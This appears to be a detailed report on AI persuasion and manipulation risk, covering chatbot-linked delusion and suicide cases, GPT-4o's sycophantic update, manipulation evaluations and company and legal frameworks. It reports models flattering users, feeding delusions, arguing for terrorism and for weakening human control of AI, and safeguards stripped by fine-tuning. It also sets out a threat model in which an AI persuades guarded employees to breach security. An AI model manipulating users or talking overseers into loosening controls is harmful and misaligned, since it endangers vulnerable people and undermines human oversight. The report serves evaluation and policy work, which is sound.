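One of the best-documented cases is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reconstructed his case from the chat transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after he described his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly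 not real.

The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote and that Brooks's belief grew as the conversation went on, but not what would have happened to him without the chatbot. Still, a delusion built around ideas that ChatGPT supplied and praised is stronger evidence of influence than a diagnosis that merely follows heavy use.

#### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that over several months ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility. In its reply to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

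Both sides agree that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length, but they disagree about whether the conversations caused his death. Both accounts of the transcript could be accurate, since a model can recommend a helpline many times and still write something harmful in between.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and the others, including one from Brooks, alleged delusions and other psychological harm. In an earlier case, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after his death in 2024. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, which left undecided whether the chatbot caused his death.

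OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. Safety tests that use short conversations could therefore miss the failures that matter most in these cases.

#### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

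OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so the training pushed the model towards agreement. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery.

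The episode shows that a company can make a model more manipulative by accident and release it to a huge number of people, but not that the update caused any particular death or delusion. Withdrawing the update did not remove the problem, since Brooks's conversation took place afterward.

#### How common such cases are

OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT's users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

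| Sign in a user's conversations in a given week | Share of users | Per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

These rates measure distress among users and don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened it. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and many people may turn to ChatGPT because they already feel ill. Some may get help from it. Researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use the chatbot, or follow users from before they started, to find out whether it makes people worse. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change considerably.

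The persuasion experiments reveal little about these cases. Researchers chose the position that the model argued for, and the argument usually lasted a few minutes. ChatGPT seems to have influenced Brooks by agreeing with him, developing his ideas and restating them more confidently than he had. Kalla's field experiment lasted eight weeks, but occasional arguments about one economic policy are very different from hours of daily conversation about a user's own life.

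A longer trial might not settle the matter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% of users a week, fewer than one person in a group that size would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania.

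## Tests for manipulation that AI companies run on their models

A company needs to test how persuasive a model is before propagandists or vulnerable users can use it, and it needs to know which result would count as too persuasive. OpenAI's early tests compared how persuasive models and forum users were, or had one model try to trick another. Google now runs experiments in which people make choices about politics, money and health. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether a model will try to talk someone into violence.

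### OpenAI's forum test and games

One of OpenAI's tests in 2024 used r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich team later posted undisclosed AI comments. Models wrote replies to posts from the forum, and people judged how persuasive these were compared with replies by human users. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) notes that such tests are cheap and low-risk but sacrifice personalisation, because the person who judges the reply is not the person who held the opinion.

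OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that February, gives the rules and results of two games between models. GPT-4o played the victim in both.

- In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist. GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and how much it gave away.
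- In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, and the tested model loses if GPT-4o can then guess the word.

GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations and won MakeMeSay 72% of the time, the best results of any model tested. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, took the largest share of the money (21%), although it won only 24% of its MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o did. GPT-4.5 had found that it could succeed often by asking for just $2 or $3. If it had received $3 every time GPT-4o paid, the two models' takings would compare as follows:

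- GPT-4.5: 57% × $3 = $1.71 per conversation
- Deep research: 21% × $100 = $21 per conversation

On that assumption, deep research took about 12 times as much money as GPT-4.5 but ranked below it on the other two measures. The games evidently don't measure a single persuasive ability, and a company could reach opposite conclusions about which model is more dangerous depending on which score it chose.

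OpenAI rated the risk from each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical. According to the online edition of its *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could release a model only if its rating was Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was High or below. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium both for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not say which scores in the games would have raised the persuasion rating to High and blocked the release.

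OpenAI already had doubts about these tests and wrote that it was reconsidering its approach, because the real risk also depends on how people personalise persuasive material, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and neither game tests for those. Two months later, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic capability.

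### Google DeepMind's early tests with people

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its open model of that name, describes three persuasion tests on people recruited through Prolific.

In Charm Offensive, participants said whether the model had human traits, such as being funny. The larger Gemma 2 model did better than Google's Gemini 1.0 models. In Hidden Agenda, participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn something, while the model tried to get them to take a particular action. Every model succeeded with some participants. The Gemma team thought this was probably because people trust a study on Prolific. That trust is a problem for any test of how easily a stranger could deceive someone.

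In Web of Lies, the model tried to move people towards the right or the wrong answer to a question. Human persuaders shifted beliefs by about 20 points (±13) towards right answers and 23 points (±14) towards wrong ones. Gemma 2 was significantly worse than the humans at persuading people of wrong answers.

A reassuring safety result like that one can quickly become outdated. In the quiz experiment of February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled people more effectively than paid human persuaders did. The two tests used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress.

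### The 2026 study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's largest test on Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, they studied three subjects:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national policy, such as replacing farm subsidies in India. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (worth $3 in the US) to a civic group.
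- **Finance.** Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask for professional advice and stake a small real bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** Participants chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

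The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and civic groups, and told participants so afterwards. A computer assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

1. With explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
2. With non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
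3. In the control condition, participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. The researchers checked whether belief grew stronger among people who started out neutral or on the model's side, and whether people who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. The table compares the two AI conditions with the cards.

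| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Both did better | Both did better, explicit steering most | Non-explicit steering did worse |
| Changed sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only explicit steering did better |
| Agreed to act in principle | Both did better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Committed money | No significant difference | Both did better | No significant difference |

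The AI made people more willing to commit money only in the finance task, where the commitment was a bet that might pay off. In the health task, the cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safeguards. The poor results in health therefore do not necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate on that subject.

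Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the latter two showed no significant difference.

#### How often the model manipulated and how well it worked

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. A language model checked each reply for eight of them:

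- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. So the model sometimes manipulated people when it had only been given a goal, which is a concern for any business that tells a chatbot to sell something.

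The explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics in about 3.4 times as many replies, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the public policy outcomes. How often a model manipulated was therefore a poor guide to how much it changed people's minds. Because both versions were trying to persuade, the result suggests that manipulation added little to ordinary persuasion. It does not show that a model is harmless when it avoids manipulative tactics. The result is consistent with the Levers study, in which giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy.

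Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that included them. People were more likely to do so when the model maligned other groups or made the user doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

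The list of tactics also leaves out inventing statistics and misleading people with carefully selected facts, the methods models used to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. A model that relied on those methods could appear almost free of manipulation.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google uses tests like these to decide whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

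Gemini 3 Pro did not reach Google's threshold for manipulation, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The decision rested mainly on an experiment with 610 British participants. Of these, 421 were assigned a model with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade.

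Google reported that the results did not come near its "alert threshold", which it sets to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. It did not give a figure for that threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the results were.

The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was no more manipulative than its predecessor is weak evidence, because the experiment was small. The rule for planning experiments used earlier for campaign texts can also give the smallest difference that a study is likely to detect. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, and about half of them had changed their minds, the calculation would be:

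- Smallest detectable difference = √(16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 421) = about 10 percentage points

If the new model changed the minds of 5% more participants than the old one, the experiment would probably have missed the difference. Several small increases in a row could each look like no change. Comparing every new model with one fixed older model, as well as with the model just before it, would make a gradual increase easier to see.

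Google's test is still at an early stage. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, describes the manipulation level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, as well as models that can act on their own. It is also looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities that xAI assesses.

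### Whether a model will try

A highly persuasive model is less dangerous if it refuses to argue for terrorism. Kowal and colleagues, a team led by researchers at FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure how willing models are to argue for harmful positions. It covers 600 statements on topics ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and crimes such as mass murder and torture.

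The researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, and a separate copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the tested model's replies is an attempt to persuade. Because the user is simulated, the researchers can test topics, such as support for mass murder, that would be unethical in an experiment with people.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that someone who wanted a better world might have to consider joining the terrorist group ISIS. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus each tried to persuade users in about 30% of the conversations about serious crimes, and GPT-4o did so in 59 of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused.

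GPT-4o always refused when the researchers asked it directly for help with the same crimes. Its safeguards were much better at stopping it from helping a user commit murder than from talking a user into it. The safeguards were also easy to remove. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, it attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time for every type of crime.

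The results do not seem to depend much on the choice of judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 84% of the time. When the researchers tried five different judges and two simulated users, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 56–74% of the conversations about crimes. But the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude, Grok and Gemini usually agreed.

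Most of the models were also willing to argue for weakening human control of AI. This matters for the scenario in which a misaligned AI wins over the people meant to control it, but Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that following an explicit instruction is different from secretly building someone's trust. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a version of the test without the instruction to persuade. A small Qwen model made no attempts to promote serious crimes, even when the researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it act "evil". That is mildly reassuring about small models but little evidence about a frontier model with aims of its own.

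### Whether the scores track severe harm

Outranking forum users is a low bar for a catastrophic capability. If 100,000 people have commented on r/ChangeMyView, 1,000 of them are in the top 1%, and society has coped with them. A model with the same skill could do more damage because it can hold millions of conversations at once, but its rank does not measure that. Once a model outranks every commenter, the ranking also cannot show whether later models are more persuasive.

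The games have a different problem. GPT-4o didn't need money and had nobody to warn it about con artists, and a model could beat it by exploiting a quirk that people don't share. Kowal and colleagues note that many researchers dispute whether language models can stand in for people in such tests. A game could still serve as a cheap early warning if the models that win it are also the most persuasive with people. Checking this would require running both kinds of test on the same models.

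Google's experiments use real people, which makes them much better evidence of persuasive ability, though the effects they measure are still far from severe harm. A biologist can check whether a model helps with a step needed to make a weapon, but there is no similar list of steps from a changed opinion about farm subsidies to thousands of deaths. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they tested only one-to-one conversations, not the use of a model to write propaganda, and only partly addressed the manipulation of whole groups.

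### What a better test would measure

A better test would be designed around a particular kind of harm. For fraud and propaganda, where the damage depends on quantity, a useful test would compare the model's cost per success with a human team's. A model that persuades slightly fewer people than a professional scammer at a thousandth of the cost is more dangerous than the scammer, even though it would score lower on a test of average persuasiveness.

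For an AI trying to escape its controls, the average matters much less, because one person with the right access may be enough. Suppose a model could talk 1% of guarded employees into breaking a security rule, and it approached 100 of them independently:

- Chance that all 100 refuse: 0.99^100 = 37%
- Chance that at least one agrees: 100% − 37% = 63%

A 1% success rate would probably be enough here, though it would look negligible in a persuasion experiment. By the rule for rare events used earlier, a company would need about 300 attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1% (3 ÷ 300). Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An AI company could run a similar exercise with employees who agree in advance to be tested but don't know when. These employees would have a job to protect and a good reason to refuse, unlike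 paid survey participants.

Such a test should also last for weeks, because both OpenAI's experience with influence operations and the cases of harmed users suggest that repeated contact matters. It should include a version of the model without safeguards, since Kowal and colleagues found them easy to remove. Before running the test, the company should publish what result would delay a release, so that it can't decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

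## How company policies and laws classify persuasion

OpenAI listed persuasion among its catastrophic risks in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. By the end of September 2025, the European Union and Google had added manipulation to their own lists. All three could draw on roughly the same experiments, but they disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe, especially whether harm counts if it builds up slowly enough for people to respond.

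### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI called these the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category included tests for deception and for social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access).

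OpenAI rated a model by the highest level of human persuasiveness it could match at little cost. Persuading people well normally takes a lot of work, such as holding a personal conversation or producing a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no effort or expense.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Danger OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
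| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Significant help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

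OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated Medium and sought to prevent the dangers that began at High. It therefore accepted the risk of models that could persuade cheaply, with moderate skill and on a huge scale, even though it expected scammers to use such models.

#### Which level the 2026 models would reach

The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were clearly above OpenAI's Medium level. OpenAI's benchmark for that level is a conversation with a randomly assigned person. The trial tested almost exactly that, using random laypeople, and the AI's effect was nearly three times as large as the laypeople's.

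The High level is harder to judge because OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent". The phrase suggests someone like the leader of a mass movement. If the standard is skill in a single conversation, the models probably qualify. They beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, and there is little reason to think a famous politician would do better in an anonymous typed chat.

If the comparison is about total influence, nothing suggests the models are close to a national leader, who has followers, press coverage and years of accumulated trust. In Kalla's field experiment, users had a chatbot for eight weeks, and it barely changed their views. At this level, OpenAI was concerned about the outcome of elections, which fits the second reading better.

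OpenAI has since written in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. By that standard, a High rating for the 2026 models would be defensible. That rating would not necessarily have blocked their release, because OpenAI's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A model that reliably refused to run scams or political campaigns might have dropped back to Medium.

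The models are far below the Critical level, which requires persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Just under half of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, and they only had to move a slider to show that support.

### Why OpenAI removed the category

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness, although recent models had already reached the Medium risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the framework's revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

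OpenAI explains why it dropped persuasion in one paragraph of the new framework. It wrote that the framework covers only severe harm of a specific kind, and that persuasion "risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI continued some work on persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models after release. OpenAI also said it would keep studying users' emotional well-being and investigating influence operations. It supported C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, and state legislation on the same subject.

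The investigations have exposed real operations. Records of origin could help people recognise a fake video, but they offer less protection against a persuasive argument, which works about as well with an AI label as without one.

Monitoring after release also finds problems only once users have encountered them. Ten days after OpenAI published the new framework, it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The old persuasion tests would probably have missed that problem too, because they did not measure flattery.

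### Persuasion and the five criteria

Under OpenAI's criteria, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a policy published by Meta. It did not say which of them persuasion fails.

#### Plausible

Persuasion meets OpenAI's requirement for an identifiable chain of causes from the model to severe harm. Fraud meets it most easily, because criminals already carry out every step, from finding a victim to collecting the money, and a model would only have to do more of it. In 2023, OpenAI also described a path to severe harm through elections.

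#### Measurable

Persuasion tests don't yet track the potential for severe harm as closely as OpenAI wants, although researchers can measure changes of opinion precisely. In the petition experiments, changes in attitude did not predict signatures. In OpenAI's games, the same two models ranked in opposite orders depending on which score was used.

OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests whether a model can help with each. Persuasion has no established test of that kind, so for now it does not meet the criterion.

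#### Severe

Persuasion meets OpenAI's criterion in theory, because the criterion requires only a plausible scenario and mass fraud could be severe enough. Nobody has observed AI persuasion causing harm on the scale OpenAI requires, and most of the influence operations that companies have caught had small audiences. However, OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, and its concern about AI-made pandemics depends on the same reasoning.

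#### New

OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could have achieved it at the same scale, or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. Propaganda and fraud can therefore qualify, even though both are ancient. In the 2026 trial, conversations typically took 14 minutes and laypeople earned £12 an hour, which gives a rough idea of what human persuaders cost.

- Working time for a million conversations: 1,000,000 × 14 ÷ 60 = about 233,000 hours
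- Wages: 233,000 × £12 = £2.8 million
- Staff needed for a year, at 1,800 hours each: 233,000 ÷ 1,800 = about 130 people

A government could easily have paid for that in 2021, but mass persuasion would be new for a small group of criminals. If a model costs 10p per conversation, they could hold the same million conversations for £100,000 with hardly any staff. The quality of the persuasion would be new for everyone, since nobody could hire 130 world-class debaters for a year.

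AI saves the persuader's time but doesn't reduce the cost of getting a million people to start a conversation. Persuasion meets this criterion for fraud and small groups, and less clearly for state propaganda.

#### Instantaneous or irremediable

Persuasion is probably excluded mainly because changes of opinion can be undone. Most of the AI's effect in the 2026 trial faded within months, and corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments.

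People can change their opinions back, but someone talked into violence, or an engineer talked into copying a secret model to an outside computer, cannot undo the act. So the persuasion in the experiments does not meet the criterion, but some acts that persuasion might cause would.

OpenAI has also applied the criterion broadly to AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. It tracks this category because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". The harm it fears is also indirect, since AI progress could become too fast for people to oversee and have consequences that are hard to predict. A similar argument could be made for persuasion if a model became good enough at it to stop people from noticing or correcting its influence.

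#### The list OpenAI left persuasion off

OpenAI could reasonably keep persuasion off its main list because persuasion fails the criteria on measurement and timing. That is a poor reason to ignore it, though, because OpenAI created a second list, called "Research Categories", for abilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These include some that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and OpenAI promises to develop better tests for the abilities on this list. Persuasion seems to fit the description, yet OpenAI left it off this list too.

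Parts of the old persuasion category survive in OpenAI's research categories. One of these, long-range autonomy, covers a model that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers models that deceive people in order to undermine safeguards. OpenAI therefore still plans to study models that trick an employee into giving them access, but it dropped persuasion by people who use a model to sway voters or customers.

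### Mowshowitz's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, because other companies' comparable policies didn't cover it.

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that it makes sense to leave out harms people can repair as they go. But he thinks a persuasive model could prevent such repairs by convincing people that nothing is wrong. They would then not want to stop it, so a harm that looks reversible in theory may never be reversed. A model at the old Critical level, he adds, could persuade people that it was not at that level. He doubts that society could cope with such a model, and argues that a company should track a danger long before it arrives.

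His argument is strong for the Critical level, but it does not apply well to current models. Quiz-takers who caught Claude in a false argument followed it less afterwards, so they had not lost the ability to change their minds. Controlled experiments also give some protection against a model that persuades its evaluators to give it a low rating, because the researchers who compare the groups don't have to talk to it.

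The argument for tracking a danger early is harder to answer. OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests when its models were rated Medium for persuasion. A year later, researchers outside the company found that leading models, including one of OpenAI's, could beat champion debaters. OpenAI's current framework has no risk level that such a result could trigger.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. OpenAI says in its announcement (2026) that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

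The legal document covers four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for the other three risks, but gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

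Monitoring makes sense when the threat is an influence operation, because the damage depends on what the operators do with the text and how many people see it, and a test before release can't measure either. But OpenAI also needs to know what to look for and how urgently, which depends partly on how persuasive the model is. A test before release can measure that, so a company can use both methods.

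OpenAI may change its main framework again. Constantin reported that in August 2026, after one of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, security and keeping models under control during training. The plans do not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, rates the models on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework when it rated Astra in September.

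### Google's manipulation level

Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, published in April 2026. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

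Each part of that definition excludes something:

- "Systematically" excludes a model that succeeds now and then by luck.
- "Beliefs and behavior" excludes a model that only moves answers on a questionnaire.
- "High stakes contexts" excludes a model that is good at selling books.
- "Over the course of interactions" seems to exclude a model that writes excellent propaganda for people who never talk to it.
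- The extra harm is relative to a world without generative AI, so a model that only replaces existing propaganda does not count.

Google also classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm. This category excludes accidental manipulation, such as when a chatbot feeds a user's delusions because training has made it too agreeable. Google's separate rules on misaligned AI would cover a model that manipulated its own overseers.

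Before releasing a model that reaches this level, Google has to produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Among other factors, Google may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little danger. That could be a large exception for persuasion, because small open models can already be made highly persuasive, and every company could justify its own release by citing the others' models.

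#### Why Google recommends only moderate security

Google also recommends how well a company should protect each dangerous model from theft. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. For manipulation it recommends "Security Level 2+", which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced groups that do not work for a state. Stronger protection slows research down, and Google says manipulation does not justify that slowdown because of the "lower velocity" of the harm and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse.

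The first reason is that manipulation takes time. A thief who stole a manipulative model would still have to reach and manipulate people, which gives others a chance to notice. The second is that society can protect itself. Google does not list these defences, but they presumably include journalism, fact-checking, moderation by social networks and ordinary scepticism.

Of these defences, corrections and letting people see a chatbot's instructions worked well in experiments, but AI labels did not. Slowness helps only if someone notices what is happening, and a campaign that changed one vote in a thousand would be almost impossible to detect.

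Google recommends the same moderate level of security for models that could be used for manipulation as for models that help with major cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It recommends more security only for models that speed up or automate AI research. Its reasoning for weapons differs from its reasoning for manipulation, however. Google accepts that theft of a model that helps with weapons could be highly damaging, but thinks the people who would gain most from it lack the skill to steal it. That argument would not work for manipulation, because governments with propaganda agencies would be among the most likely users and some of them are very capable of stealing models, though they may not need to when good open models are free.

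In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added a lower type of threshold for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It set one for weapons and one for misaligned models, but none for manipulation. A model that made ordinary fraud much worse, but not on a severe scale, would therefore cross no threshold in the framework, though Google's other policies could still apply.

Google and OpenAI seem to agree on much. Both think society has a large role in the defence, and both call their approach to manipulation exploratory. Google treated how slowly the harm develops as a reason for lighter protection, while OpenAI, if the fifth criterion was the deciding one, treated it as a reason to leave persuasion out. Google's choice has the practical advantage of requiring it to keep testing, even if its tests are still crude.

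### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy focused on the danger that people would misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons, and the danger that a model would act autonomously. It did not make persuasion a separate category.

In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous. It said it was consulting experts, but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about. It therefore left the question open, unlike OpenAI, which decided that persuasion did not belong on its list.

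Anthropic had more evidence than most companies when it wrote this, because it had published its own comparison of Claude with human writers six months earlier. Anthropic deals with political misuse through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations, much as OpenAI does.

### European law

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation in two places, one concerned with harm to individuals and the other with harm to society.

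Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

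The Act's ban can apply when only one person is harmed, so it is not limited to catastrophes. Much persuasion falls outside the ban, such as a chatbot using accurate facts to change someone's mind about pensions. A chatbot that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory is being deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely. According to the Act's preamble, the ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm.

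The second set of rules applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must always consider four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

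The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The second group could include a minister, a general or the head of an AI company, so the definition covers more than propaganda.

The EU classifies persuasion differently from OpenAI largely because it defines harm more broadly. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic losses. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. If an election were decided by deception but nobody was killed or gravely injured and there was no measurable economic loss, it would not be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it could be under the EU's.

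The Code also asks signatories to set measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's legal framework has a heading for manipulation in its chapter on tiers but defines no tiers under it, so it is unclear how the company intends to meet that request.

### California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

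- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

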